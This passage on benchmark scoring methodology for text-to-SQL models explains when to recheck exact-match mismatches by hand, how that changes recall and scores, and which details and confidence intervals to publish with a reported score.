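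The more demanding check is also worthwhile when a ranking matters and a difference in recall could explain the gap between the scores. If *s* is near 1, the lower-scoring model is actually better when the ratio of its recall to the other model's is below the ratio of the lower score to the higher one. For scores of 0.32 and 0.42, this means its recall is less than 76% of the other's. The two recalls estimated from Spider, 0.70 and 0.95, differ by about that much. A comparison before and after fine-tuning needs the check for the same reason.

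Rechecking only the mismatches saves money, particularly for good models. On a test of 5,000 requests, a score of 0.322 leaves 3,390 commands to check, while a score of 0.85 leaves 750. Suppose the second check accepts 90% of the correct commands that failed to match and 3% of the wrong ones. In the first example, recall rises from 0.40 to 0.94 and the score from 0.322 to 0.76, much closer to the true 0.80. Wrong commands that matched still count as correct, so the procedure also checks a sample of matches.

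Several things belong beside the published score:

- the scoring program, its version, and the version of the references
- every model's raw outputs, so that others can rescore them
- the number of invalid commands and refusals
- the number of commands checked by hand for each model, and how many of the matches and mismatches were correct
- a second score from a different method, where one exists, as *OptiSQL* does by reporting execution accuracy alongside canonical exact match
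- a confidence interval, with a statement of which uncertainty it covers

An interval based only on the number of test requests leaves out the possibly much larger uncertainty from the hand-checked sample. Crayton checked 48 responses per condition and got a corrected difference of 3.2 points between two conditions, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim in such cases instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. If the difference between two models has an interval like that, the test hasn't established which one is better.
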